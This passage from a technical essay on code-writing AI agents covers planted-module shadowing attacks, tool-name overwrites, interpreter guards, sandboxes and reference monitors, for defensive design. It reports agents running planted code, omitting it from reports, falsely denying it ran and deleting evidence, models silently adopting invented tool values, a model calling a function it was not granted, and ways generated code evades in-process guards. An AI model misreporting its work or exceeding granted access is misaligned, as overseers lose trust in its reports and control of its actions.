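In direct shadowing, the planted file had the name of a module that programs usually import themselves. In indirect shadowing, it had the name of a module that other libraries usually import, so a program could load the file without importing it directly. Agents wrote an explicit import of the shadowed module in 41 of the 45 direct trials, but in only 8 of the 45 indirect ones.

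Software that people run has the same weakness. *CVE-2026-5271* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a case in Python's install manager. The manager generated commands, such as `pip`, that included the current folder in the import path, so anyone who ran one in a folder that an attacker controlled could have loaded the attacker's module.

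### What happened in 90 trials

In each trial, an agent received a one-sentence request to process some data. The agent worked in a virtual machine with no network connection, in a folder that held the data and the planted file. The planted file provided everything in the genuine module, so the task could work normally, but importing it also wrote a harmless marker file to disk. All models used the same simple agent software, and each attempted the task three times in each condition.

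A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. Yang and colleagues counted the planted code as having run only if both this record and the agent's command history confirmed it.

The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. It ran in 51% of trials under direct shadowing (23 of 45) and 87% under indirect shadowing (39 of 45), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Nine models ran the code more often under indirect shadowing, and the other six ran it equally often in both. In 45 of the 62 trials where the code ran, it ran again at a later step.

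Three trials per condition are too few to tell much about any single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model that never ran the planted code, but it had only six trials, so the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 39%. A model that ran the code in all three indirect trials could have a true rate as low as 37%. The totals across models are more reliable, but they come from one agent system and one kind of task, and some agents may have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested.

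### Recognising the problem and acting on it

Agents displayed the planted file's contents before its code had run in 80 of the 90 trials, but the code later ran in 59 of those 80. Many agents described what the file did without realising that an import would load it. Agents explicitly identified the shadowing in 22 direct trials and 7 indirect ones, counting only what they wrote up to the step where the code first ran.

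The code ran in 10 of these 29 trials (34%), compared with 52 of the other 61 (85%). Most of the 29 were direct trials, where the code ran less often anyway, but the gap also appears within each condition. Under direct shadowing, the code ran in 27% of trials with recognition and 74% of trials without it. Under indirect shadowing, the rates were 57% and 92%.

These figures do not show that recognising shadowing prevented the code from running. Models that recognise shadowing may also be more careful in other ways, and the researchers did not control which agents recognised it. Models also differ in how much of their reasoning they show, so some agents may have recognised shadowing without writing it down.

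The table shows the number of trials in which the planted code ran, grouped by what the agent had written and how it protected itself.

| What the agent had written | Effective safeguard | Only some runs isolated | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the shadowing | 0 of 16 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Showed some other awareness of risk | 0 of 1 | 10 of 10 | 17 of 17 |
| Showed no awareness of risk | 0 of 8 | 9 of 9 | 16 of 16 |

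All 25 trials with an effective safeguard stayed clean, but this is partly true by definition. Yang and colleagues called a safeguard effective if the agent kept the workspace off the start of the import path in every run, removed the danger in time, or never loaded the module. Each of these removes something the planted code needs to run.

Isolating only some runs helped much less, since the code still ran in 22 of 25 such trials. One Gemini 3.8 Flash agent began with isolated runs, then deliberately imported the module to test its theory. A Qwen3.8-Max agent wrote that it should not run the file, then used a library that imported the file.

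GPT-6 Astra expressed no concern in any of its six trials, but it always ran Python from outside the workspace. It may therefore have avoided the planted file because of where it ran Python, not because it could spot the file.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing a risk and avoiding it. The researchers gave agents 263 risky skills, which are packages of instructions and code from public marketplaces. Some agents warned about a risk but took the risky action anyway, or warned only afterwards. Even the safest combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, acted unsafely in 17% of cases.

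### Keeping the workspace off the import path

The pipeline can prevent this kind of shadowing without relying on the model. Python's `-I` option (isolated mode) leaves the script's folder and the current folder off the import path and ignores environment variables that could add other folders. The narrower `-P` option, available since Python 3.11, only stops Python from adding the script's folder or the current folder to the start of the import path. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONSAFEPATH` does the same as `-P`.

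These protections are optional because many programs need to import files from their own folder. The proposal for the narrower option, *Add -P command line option to not add sys.path[0]*, notes that developers had discussed changing the default several times without reaching a consensus. A pipeline that needs local modules can add their folder to the search path after the standard library, so a local file cannot hide a standard module. The pipeline should apply the setting to every run because partial isolation often failed.

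Neither option prevents an ordinary overwrite. A program that defines its own `stock_level` still calls that version in isolated mode, because the definition does not depend on the import path.

### What the agents reported

In 49 of the 62 trials where the planted code ran, the agent finished without mentioning the problem in a final report. Agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 trials, counting the steps after the code ran, so in at least 33 trials the agent showed awareness but did not report the problem. Agents identified the shadowing itself in 28 trials, but in 18 of those only after the step where the code first ran.

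Three agents mentioned the problem but denied that the code had run. The file monitor recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those trials. The study does not establish whether the agents were mistaken or deliberately misleading.

The folder's final state could also be misleading. Agents deleted the marker in six of the affected trials and overwrote it in four. In another trial, an agent saved its own report at the marker's location even though the planted code had never run.

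Reports on ordinary programming work have similar problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, and most of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent tested a plugin with a mock and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

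Reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) covers 5,851 sessions, in which agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since half the sessions had 59 actions or more. But the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An agent that planned to query the warehouse database but used a stand-in could therefore report that it had queried the database.

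Asking an agent specific questions recovers much of what its report leaves out. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about the work agents had done on 37 coding tasks. A model that read only the agents' reports got 52% of the answers right, compared with 93% for the same model with the full record. The agents got 94% right when asked directly. A pipeline could include a question about whether every stock count came from the real tool, but the three false denials are a reason to check the answer.

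### When the model wrote the replacement itself

The low recognition rates in the shadowing experiment may not apply to a model's own overwrites. In that experiment, someone else had planted the code, and the agent had to discover it. A model that defines `stock_level` itself has the definition in its own output, at least until the pipeline shortens its context. The overwrite may be a deliberate workaround, for example because the database was down.

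The clues also differ. The planted file did not interfere with the genuine module's functions, so nothing in the task's results indicated a problem. A false `stock_level`, however, returns a wrong count, which the model might notice if the number is implausible.

Models are less likely to notice a plausible wrong value than an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) interfered with the tools that six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were using for multi-step tasks. The models treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 27% of trials where the call had succeeded, so in some of the 59% they may not have detected the wrong value.

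Models can also notice a wrong value and use it anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and altered the numbers their code printed. On average, the models adopted the wrong result in 36% of cases, although they could solve 85% of the problems without running code. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong result, their reasoning mentioned the conflict in 88% and 96% of runs. Across this test and a similar one with web search, the models warned the user in only 4% of the runs where they adopted false information.

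Instructions help only partly. Telling six of those models to verify conflicting results reduced how often they adopted the altered numbers from 40% to 30%. When Kraishan asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result, they caught no more of the wrong values than without that instruction. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) told four models never to make up a value that had not come from a tool. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17% to 14% of runs with a faulty tool, but did not fall when the tool returned incomplete data that looked valid. The models in these three studies were mostly older or smaller than the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

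These results show that a pipeline should not depend on a model to notice or disclose its own overwrite, though they do not measure how often it would. A warning from the agent is a good reason to investigate, but silence or an assurance that the tool worked cannot replace the host's call log.

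## Can the interpreter refuse or undo an overwrite?

An interpreter can refuse or undo an overwrite, although Python does neither by default. A pipeline can reject a program that defines its own `stock_level`, send calls to the real tool regardless of what the program defined, or restore the tool afterwards. These guards can all run in the same process as the generated code. They work well against accidental overwrites but poorly against code that tries to get around them.

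The smolagents library treats two common kinds of overwrite differently. Its local interpreter stops with an error if a program assigns a value to a tool's name. If the program uses `def` to define a function with that name, the interpreter raises no error, but later calls still reach the tool instead of the new function.

### A rule in the prompt

A pipeline can simply ask the model not to reuse the names:

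```
rule = "stock_level and reorder are working tools. Do not reuse their names."
program = model(rule + task)
exec(program, namespace)
```

Nothing enforces the rule. If the program defines `stock_level` anyway, the last line runs it.

The default smolagents prompt has a rule like this. The early-2025 version in Hugging Face's *Building good agents* reads "Don't name any new variable with the same name as a tool" and gives `final_answer` as an example. An agent uses that tool to submit its answer, and `final_answer` is also an obvious name for a variable, so the rule seems aimed at accidental collisions. The rule does not mention functions.

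Two other rules in the same prompt could encourage an overwrite when a tool fails. One forbids repeating a tool call with the same arguments, and the other begins "Don't give up!" If `stock_level("bolts")` times out, an agent that follows both rules literally can't retry the call or stop, so writing a made-up `stock_level` is one of its few remaining options. Whether the rules have this effect in practice is unknown.

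Symbolica, which makes a framework for agents that write code, has a broader rule in its prompt that forbids the model to define any function or class except for temporary use within the same block of code. This would help with a false `stock_level` that persists from turn 2 to turn 9, but the warehouse program would still comply, because it calls its false `stock_level` two lines after defining it. The prompt also lets the model raise an `AgentError` with a reason when a task is impossible.

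A rule in the prompt can also differ from what the interpreter enforces, as the smolagents rule about variables does. DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models, has a way to keep the two consistent. Its interpreter class has a text called `execution_instructions`, which describes the environment's limits. DSPy's RLM, a module in which a model works by writing code, copies that text into the prompt. A developer who writes a custom interpreter can supply a different text, so an interpreter that refuses certain names could also list them there.

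Do and colleagues found that written rules alone barely changed how often agents altered functions they should have left alone. A rule is therefore more useful for explaining a guard that the pipeline enforces than as a guard by itself.

### Rejecting a program before it runs

The scan that lists the names a program binds can also work as a gate:

```
reserved = {"stock_level", "reorder"}
clashes = names_bound(program) & reserved

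if clashes:
    send_to_model("Not run. These names belong to tools:", clashes)
else:
    exec(program, namespace)
```

The names in the first line are reserved, so the pipeline does not let others define them. The original warehouse program would stop here, before its false count could affect anything.

Checking first has an advantage over an error during the run. Consider this program:

```python
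if stock_level("bolts") < 20:
    reorder("bolts")
stock_level = 12
```

Suppose a program orders bolts and then overwrites a tool on its last line. If the interpreter raises an error only when it reaches that line, the order has already been placed, and rerunning the corrected program could place it twice. If the pipeline rejects the whole program before running the first line, the agent can correct it without side effects.

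False alarms cost more here than they do in measurement, where a person can discard them later. This function is correct and quite natural:

```python
def needs_order(stock_level):
    return stock_level < 20
```

A strict check rejects `needs_order` because its parameter has a tool's name. The model then has to rewrite the program, which takes another turn. A narrower check would cover only names bound at the top level and names that a function declares `global`. It would accept `needs_order`, but it would also accept a fake `stock_level` defined inside another function. For a tool with a distinctive name, the strict check is probably worth the occasional lost turn. For a tool called `search`, renaming the tool would be easier.

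The gate misses the same things as the scan, including `setattr` and functions that do the tool's job under a new name. A pipeline can also ban `setattr`, but that would reject some harmless programs.

### Names that developers register

Some frameworks check tool names independently of the model's code. According to *DuplicateToolNameError*, TanStack's open-source JavaScript library for AI applications raises an error if a developer supplies two tools with the same name. This usually happens when the developer includes an ordinary function called `web_search` alongside the model provider's search tool of the same name. Providers reject such a pair, so the library stops before it builds the request.

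DSPy's RLM likewise rejects a developer's tool if it has the same name as a function that RLM supplies, such as `llm_query`. Synalinks, another framework for language-model programs, also has reserved names.

These checks prevent a collision when two developers each register a `stock_level` for different warehouses, since one function could hide the other. But a check at registration covers only the names that developers register. The model writes its program later, and a `def stock_level` in that program does not register a tool. To protect the tool from generated code, the pipeline has to compare the same list with the names that each program binds, or protect the name while the program runs. A developer who reads that a framework has "reserved names" needs to find out whether it checks them at registration, in generated programs, or both.

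### How smolagents looks up a name

By default, smolagents runs the model's program in a local interpreter written in Python. The interpreter parses the code and carries out each part of the syntax tree in turn, rather than passing the program to `exec`, so it can apply its own rules for handling names.

The interpreter keeps three dictionaries. `static_tools` holds the supplied tools, `state` holds the program's variables, and `custom_tools` holds the functions that the program defines. In outline, the source does this:

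```
to assign a value to a name:
    if the name is in static_tools: raise an error
    state[name] = value

to carry out a def:
    custom_tools[name] = the new function

to call a name:
    use the first match in state, static_tools, custom_tools
```

If a program contains `stock_level = 12`, the interpreter refuses the assignment and reports that it would erase an existing tool. With `stock_level = stock_level("bolts")`, the interpreter evaluates the right-hand side first, so the host's call log shows a real query before the assignment fails. The tool still works afterwards.

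If the program contains `def stock_level`, the interpreter accepts the definition and stores it in `custom_tools`. For ordinary calls, though, it checks `static_tools` first, so it runs the real tool instead of the model's version. The warehouse program from the start would therefore read 12 from the database and order the bolts, even though its first two lines define a function that returns 100.

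The developer aremeis has extracted this interpreter into a separate package, *pytherpreter*. According to the *Pytherpreter Reference Documentation*, generated code cannot overwrite the built-in functions that the host provides, and any assignment to one of their names raises an error. aremeis lists "improved function call resolution" among the package's changes from smolagents, so the two packages may not look up every call in the same way.

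The interpreter looks up names in `state` before `static_tools`, so the tools are safe only if nothing puts a tool's name into `state`. The check on assignments blocks the most common way this could happen, but every other statement that writes to `state` needs the same check. If an import could store a `stock_level` there, later calls would run the imported function. An interpreter that looked in `static_tools` first would not need these checks, but it would give the wrong result for `needs_order(stock_level)`, where `stock_level` should refer to the function's parameter.

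These rules apply only to the local interpreter. smolagents can also send code to a remote executor, such as a Docker container, where ordinary Python runs it. *Question*, a bug report by sadaisystems about these executors, quotes the function that prepares the tools. The function sends each tool's source code and then adds a line that binds the tool's name, which for the warehouse would look like `stock_level = StockLevelTool()`. This is an ordinary Python assignment, so a later `def stock_level` should replace the tool. The same program would use a count of 12 on the local interpreter and 100 on the remote one. A developer who moved to a remote executor for better security would lose the local interpreter's protection of tool names.

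The bug report concerns another way a tool's name can lead to the wrong function. The added line has empty brackets, so sadaisystems suspected that the remote copy always uses the tool's default settings. If a developer had set up `StockLevelTool` for a warehouse in Leeds and the default was York, the agent would get York's stock even though the model hadn't overwritten anything.

### CAMEL does the opposite

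CAMEL, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, has an interpreter based on early Hugging Face code. In its safe mode, it also executes the syntax tree itself, but it treats the two kinds of overwrite in the opposite way.

In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.interpreters.internal_python_interpreter*, the interpreter keeps the tools in the dictionary `action_space`. When it starts, it copies them into `state`, which also holds the program's variables. A `def` fails because the interpreter does not support any function definitions. Assignments and imports from permitted modules write straight to `state` without checking for a tool of the same name.

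| Generated code | smolagents, local | CAMEL, safe mode | `exec` with one dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def stock_level` that returns 100 | No error; calls reach the tool | Error | No error; calls return 100 |
| `stock_level = 12` | Error | No error; the next call fails | No error; the next call fails |
| `stock_level = reorder` | Error | No error; the next stock check places an order | No error; the next stock check places an order |

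The mistake in the last row is unlikely, but it shows that a program that cannot define functions can still silently redirect a tool by assigning another function to the tool's name.

CAMEL also has an unsafe mode, which turns off the security checks. In the same source code, this mode uses Python's `eval`, which accepts only expressions, so a `def` or an ordinary assignment is a syntax error. Unsafe mode therefore blocks these overwrites too, probably by accident. CAMEL-AI's *InternalPythonInterpreter* describes another version, which uses `eval` or `exec` with `action_space` as the global namespace. With `exec`, a `def stock_level` should replace the tool in `action_space`, unless the interpreter passes a copy.

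CAMEL's `clear_state` function discards the program's variables and makes a fresh copy of `action_space`. In safe mode this restores the real `stock_level`, because assignments change only the copy. If unsafe code has replaced the entry in `action_space` itself, `clear_state` would copy the false function instead.

### Restoring the tools before each turn

A pipeline that uses ordinary `exec` can limit how long an overwrite lasts by putting the tools back before each piece of code:

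```
tools = {"stock_level": real_stock_level, "reorder": real_reorder}

for each program the model writes:
    namespace.update(tools)
    exec(program, namespace)
```

If a test in turn 2 leaves behind a fake `stock_level`, the host restores the real tool before running the next piece of code, so a call in turn 9 gets the real count of 12. Any helper from turn 2 that calls the global `stock_level` also uses the real tool again. Unlike CAMEL's `clear_state`, `update` keeps the agent's other variables, so the agent does not have to repeat earlier work.

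Restoring the tools between turns doesn't help within a turn. The original warehouse program would still skip the order, because it defines and calls its false function in one piece of code. Some changes can also survive the restoration. If the model wrote `check = stock_level` while the false version was in place, `check` still refers to the false version. A replaced `warehouse.stock_level` stays in the module unless the host restores that too. If the tools and the program's variables are in separate dictionaries, the host must delete the program's `stock_level`, because that variable would still hide the tool's entry after a rewrite. And if the program changed the body of the original function, the host would put back the altered function.

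How often the host restores the tools also matters. The source code quoted in *llm smolagents deep dive into the smolest agent* (2025) sends the tools to the executor once, when a run starts. A run can include many turns, so with a remote executor, an overwrite in turn 2 could last until the task ends. An earlier Hugging Face design, seen in *Add streaming, various fixes* (a change to the agents in the company's Transformers library), rebuilt the code agent's table of tools before every step, while the program's variables persisted in a separate `state`. Rebuilding the table takes little compute, but it restores a tool only if the interpreter does not find something else under that name first.

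### Leaving statements out of the language

A pipeline can also run a restricted sublanguage, which is a version of Python without some of its statements:

```
allowed = {assignment, call, comparison, if, for, constant, name}

for each part of the parsed program:
    if its type is not in allowed: reject the program
    if it assigns to a reserved name: reject the program
```

With these rules, `def stock_level` fails because the sublanguage has no `def`, and `stock_level = 12` fails because the name is reserved. The program can still call the tool, compare the result with 20 and place an order. The rules don't block `setattr`, because it is an ordinary function call, so the host should also limit which functions a program may call.

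It is safer for the interpreter to accept only listed statements than to ban dangerous ones, because if a new version of Python adds another way to bind a name, the interpreter will refuse it until someone adds it to the list. A comment in CAMEL's source describes the same policy: "For now we refuse anything else."

The drawback is that a model may write a good program that the sublanguage cannot run. In the same source code, CAMEL's safe mode has no function definitions or `while` loops. An `if` must contain exactly one comparison, so safe mode accepts `if stock_level("bolts") < 20` but rejects `if low_stock`, which has none, and `if 0 < count < 20`, which has two. A model trained on ordinary Python would use all of the unsupported forms.

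The language can be larger than that. According to the *asteval documentation*, the asteval package also interprets a subset of Python, but it evaluates a much wider range of statements. DrugClaw, an agent system with its own restricted sublanguage, rejected under 1% of programs, which suggests that a well-chosen sublanguage can fit the programs a model writes for a particular kind of task. The figure does not show whether the programs that passed were longer or clumsier than they would have been in full Python, or how many of the rejected programs had tried to redefine a tool.

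Whether to exclude `def` depends on the task. An agent that checks a few stock levels can manage with `if` and `for`. One that cleans up a large data set would have to repeat code instead of putting it in a function, and it could not write a wrapper to retry a failed query. If the aim is only to protect the tools, the sublanguage can allow `def` except for reserved names.

### Saving the originals for the host

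Sometimes the host needs to call a tool itself after the generated code has run. It can save a reference beforehand:

```python
import warehouse
saved_stock_level = warehouse.stock_level

exec(program, namespace)

if saved_stock_level("bolts") < 20:
    approve_order("bolts")
```

If the program replaces `warehouse.stock_level` with a function that returns 100, the host's last check still reads 12, because `saved_stock_level` refers to the original function. The program's own calls through the module still return 100, so the saved reference protects only the host's decision.

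NodeShield restricts what packages can do in applications built on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. It saves references to original functions before untrusted code runs. This is especially useful in JavaScript, where code can replace many of the language's own functions. For example, a host might call `permitted.includes(name)` to check each request against a list of permitted tools. All lists share one `includes` function, so if generated code in the same environment replaces it with a function that always returns `true`, the host's check approves everything. A host that saved the original `includes` at the start and calls the saved one is not affected.

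The host has to save references to everything its checks rely on before any untrusted code runs. Suppose the real `stock_level` calls another function in the module, `query_database`. A program could leave `stock_level` alone and replace `warehouse.query_database` with a function that returns 100. The saved `stock_level` would then look up `query_database` in the module, call the replacement and return the false count. Saving a reference to the original `query_database` is not enough, because `stock_level` does not use that reference. The host would also have to put the original back in the module before it calls anything.

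### Error, restoration or no effect

When a program redefines a tool, a pipeline can raise an error, restore the tool silently or ignore the new definition. The last two seem more convenient because the agent keeps working and its calls reach the real tool. But the model may be relying on its own version, as in this dry run:

```python
def reorder(item):
    print("would order", item)

for item in ["bolts", "nuts"]:
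    if stock_level(item) < 20:
        reorder(item)
```

The model defines its own `reorder` to list the items it would order without ordering them. Ordinary `exec` would run that definition and print the list. The local interpreter in smolagents would guard the tool by ignoring the definition and calling the real `reorder`, so the program would order the bolts even though the model's code was careful and correct Python.

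Silent restoration creates the same problem a turn later. In turn 2, the dry run prints "would order bolts", as expected. In turn 3, the model tests the loop on more items and does not repeat the definition of `reorder`, because the session keeps its functions. The smolagents prompt includes a rule that state persists between pieces of code. If the host has restored `reorder`, the second test places real orders. This is worse than ignoring the definition from the start, because the model has just seen its own version work.

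Ignoring a wrapper does less harm when the tool only reads data, but it can still confuse the model. If the pipeline ignores a wrapper that retries `stock_level` after a timeout, the first timeout stops the program, and the model may conclude that several attempts failed. If the pipeline ignores a logging wrapper, the model may spend turns investigating why nothing appears in the log.

CAMEL's interpreter also makes another kind of silent repair, with a similar risk. If a program looks up a text key that a dictionary does not have, the interpreter uses the closest match. This helps when the model writes "bolt" and the key is "bolts". But if the dictionary has a count for "M6 bolts" and none for "M8 bolts", a lookup for "M8 bolts" would return the M6 count, because the names differ by one character. Ordinary Python would raise a `KeyError`, and the model could then query the missing item.

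The interpreter can avoid these misunderstandings by raising the error before the program does anything. For the dry run, the message could read, "Not run: `reorder` is a tool. Give your function another name." The model can then rename its function to `preview_order` and run its harmless test. Agents responded well to specific warnings in the StateMirror experiment, although those warnings concerned missing files and functions.

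The error message should also cover the case where the tool is broken. A model that wrote its own `stock_level` because the database was down can pass the check by renaming its function `get_stock`, and the false count still reaches the report. One alternative is to let the agent stop and give a reason, as Symbolica's `AgentError` does. The host's call log is still necessary, because an error about a name does not make the model use the tool.

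Restoring the original tool makes sense as a backup for overwrites that the check before the run misses, such as one through `setattr`. The host can compare each name with the saved original, put the tool back and tell the model in the output: "`reorder` now refers to the real tool again. Your version is no longer in use." A model that planned another dry run would then at least have the information to avoid placing an order.

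### Accidents and attacks

These guards suit cases where a model reuses a name by mistake. Guards in the same process as the code are not strong enough to be a security boundary, which has to hold even against code written to bypass it.

The generated code shares memory with the host, the tools and the guard. Python objects also hold references to other objects. A function, for example, holds a reference to the global names of its module. Each guard blocks certain routes through these references, but an attacker needs only one that its developers missed. Every feature that makes the interpreter more useful to the model, such as classes or more imports, can add routes. A model that was rewarded in training for tampering with its tests may also search for them, even without a human attacker.

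Hugging Face's descriptions of its interpreter have become more cautious. The documentation for the Transformers version, included in *Add streaming, various fixes*, states that running the model's code "should be safe" because the program can call only the supplied tools and `print`. The same change removed a sentence about a ban on looking up attributes. It also allowed imports from a list of safe modules, and it kept the assurance but added a warning against unsafe imports.

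Smolagents 1.25.0 came out on 14 May 2026 (Roucher, 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0*). For that version, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes the local interpreter's limits on imports and built-in functions as "making it suitable for running untrusted code". In the 1.26.0 documentation, Hugging Face describes the same limits but adds that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox", and directs anyone who needs to isolate untrusted code to a remote executor. The newer wording is more accurate. Corgea's *Hugging Face Smolagents has an Injection issue* describes a flaw in a development version of 1.25.0 that allowed code injection after an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw.

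A pipeline that uses a remote executor can still check for reserved names, which would restore some of the protection that smolagents loses when it moves away from its local interpreter. The host parses each program, rejects any that binds a tool's name, and sends the rest to the remote environment. The check is also stronger here than in a shared process, because the generated code cannot reach the function that checks it. In a shared process, code from turn 1 could replace `names_bound`, and the host would then use the replacement to check the program in turn 2.

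## What does running the tools in a separate process protect?

Running the tools in a separate process protects the tools and whatever they control, but not the program's own calculations. The generated code runs in a sandbox, while the real `stock_level` and `reorder` stay on the host. For each tool, the sandbox contains a stub, a small function that forwards calls to the host and returns the replies. The program can overwrite a stub as easily as any other function. Overwriting one does no harm to the database or the ordering system, but the program can still use an invented stock count in its answer.

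### One call through DSPy's interpreter

DSPy's `PythonInterpreter` runs generated code in Pyodide, a version of Python built for web browsers, inside Deno, a program that runs JavaScript. According to DSPy, the code cannot access the host's files, network or environment variables by default. The host and the sandbox communicate through JSON-RPC, a format for requesting function calls in JSON.

The developer supplies the tools as a dictionary of names and functions. Each function takes named arguments and returns a string, so the warehouse program has to convert the count to a number:

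```python
count = int(stock_level(item="bolts"))
if count < 20:
    reorder(item="bolts")
```

The host sends this program to the sandbox in a request called `execute`, then waits for messages. In outline, the first line of the program leads to this exchange:

```
sandbox: the stub sends a "tool_call" request for stock_level, item "bolts"
host:    finds stock_level in its own dictionary and runs it
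host:    sends back the result, "12"
sandbox: the stub returns "12" to the program
```

The host then waits for the next message, here a `tool_call` for `reorder`. When the program ends, the sandbox sends the program's result. Pydantic's interpreter, Monty, divides the work the same way.

### What changes when the program replaces the stub

```python
def stock_level(item):
    return "100"

count = int(stock_level(item="bolts"))
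if count < 20:
    reorder(item="bolts")
SUBMIT(count)
```

A program in DSPy's RLM module uses `SUBMIT` to give its final answer. Here the new `stock_level` sends no message, so the host never receives a `tool_call`, only a result with 100 in a field called `final`.

The host checks that the result has the same identifier as the `execute` request, then returns the value in `final`. A matching identifier shows that the result belongs to this request, but doesn't show that the number came from the database. RLM also checks the answer, but only for missing fields and wrong types, according to DSPy's *RLM*. The answer 100 passes because it is a valid number.

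Isolation fully provides only one of the three guarantees, that the tool's code is unchanged, because the program cannot reach the host's memory. It partly guarantees that the call reached the tool, since any request for `stock_level` that arrives at the host runs the real function, but the program can avoid sending one. It does not guarantee that the reported result came from the tool.

Running the tools in a separate process gives their effects limited protection. Only the host can place an order, so if a program replaces `reorder` with a function that prints "ordered", no order is placed. But the program could still invent a count of 3 for nuts and then call the real `reorder`, and the warehouse would buy nuts it doesn't need.

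A false stub can also outlast the program that created it, because RLM keeps the same interpreter session for a whole run. `PythonInterpreter` has a flag that records whether it has registered the tools, which suggests it creates the stubs once per session. If so, a false `stock_level` from turn 2 would still be there in turn 9.

DSPy's record of each RLM run lists only the model's reasoning, code and printed output for each step. A reader could find the false definition there, but would need a separate call log to see which tools ran. If the model runs out of turns without submitting an answer, RLM uses a model to extract one from this record, so a false count that the program printed could also reach the answer that way.

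### Testing the design against a standard from 1972

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of separation since the early 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considered the problem the US Air Force faced in letting people with different security clearances share a computer. Some of these people could write their own programs, so Anderson assumed that a malicious user might already have legitimate access.

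The study recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A current US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, repeats these requirements almost word for word.

Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help either, because the system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

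A host that holds the tools can meet the "always invoked" requirement for the database and the ordering system, as long as the sandbox has no other route to them. A developer could accidentally open one through the `PythonInterpreter` setting that allows network access to chosen addresses. If the database then accepts connections from the sandbox, a program could query it without leaving an entry in the host's call log.

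A reference monitor controls access, but a program with a false `stock_level` returns 100 from its own memory without trying to access anything. Even a perfect monitor would therefore have nothing to check and would allow the false count.

Tools are much harder to tamper with in a separate process than behind guards that share memory with the generated code. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents' tool calls, protects its interface with Python objects in a single process and acknowledges that this "does not isolate arbitrary Python code".

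DSPy also protects the files its sandbox runs from. By default, it refuses to make them writable, although a developer who supplies a custom Deno command bypasses that check. It also ignores any `package.json` file in the working folder, because such a file could make the sandbox load a different copy of Pyodide. That substitution would be similar to the module shadowing that misled agents in the experiment by Yang, Lu and colleagues.

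Isolation still depends on configuration. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-12695* describes overly permissive settings in DSPy's `PythonInterpreter` that let attackers steal sensitive files from some agents that accepted user input. The entry rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, meaning attackers could read data but not change it.

The requirement to be small is the hardest to meet. DSPy's message loop is short enough to read in a few minutes, but the separation also depends on Deno and Pyodide, which are far larger. One response is to verify the most important part. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that use a terminal, with a policy engine verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The effects of a terminal command are hard to predict, so Tether deliberately overestimates them. The effects of a request like `reorder(item="bolts")` are easier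 to predict, because it names the action and its target.

### Checking that the agent may use the function

A host must also check that the agent has permission to call each function it requests. *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes what can happen without this check. Czapla was using Solveit, an Answer.AI environment in which users can let a model call their Python functions. Claude 4.5 requested the function `add_msg`, which Czapla had not given it, and made up the arguments. The function existed in the `dialoghelper` module, so the software ran it and a new note appeared in the document.

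The software gave the model a list of permitted tools but looked up the names it requested in the user's whole session, so any function in the session would run if the model guessed its name. In another of Czapla's examples, a Claude Sonnet model that had permission only to list GitHub issues called `get_me` and obtained Czapla's email address.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. With the library's protection switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 called a forbidden function named `read_secret` after one prompt, but refused when Czapla added an exclamation mark to the same prompt. The fix took only a few lines in each of Answer.AI's libraries, which now let a call reach only the permitted tools.

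These were JSON calls, and no code overwrote anything. But a host that answers requests from a sandbox needs the same check, because generated code may request any name. The function table in OpenAI's sample program contains only the two functions offered to the model. If a developer added `delete_item` to the table for another part of the application, the sample itself would not stop a request for it.

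OpenAI advises developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even one from a program running on OpenAI's servers. The `allowed_callers` setting controls whether a model can call a tool directly, from a program, or both. The warehouse could use this setting to make `reorder` available only as a direct call.

Permission checks have limits too, because an agent can misuse authority it validly holds. Fixed rules worked as designed in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), where an external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope was lost in 1,350 trials. But files within that scope were still deleted in 31 of 42 trials that tested the misuse of valid authority. Similarly, an agent with permission to order nuts could order them because of an invented count.

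### Linking the answer to the host's records

The host can address invented values by accepting nothing from the sandbox without evidence. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar rule for a gateway between an agent and its tools. If the gateway lacks a fact, it must not silently accept the model's assertion instead.

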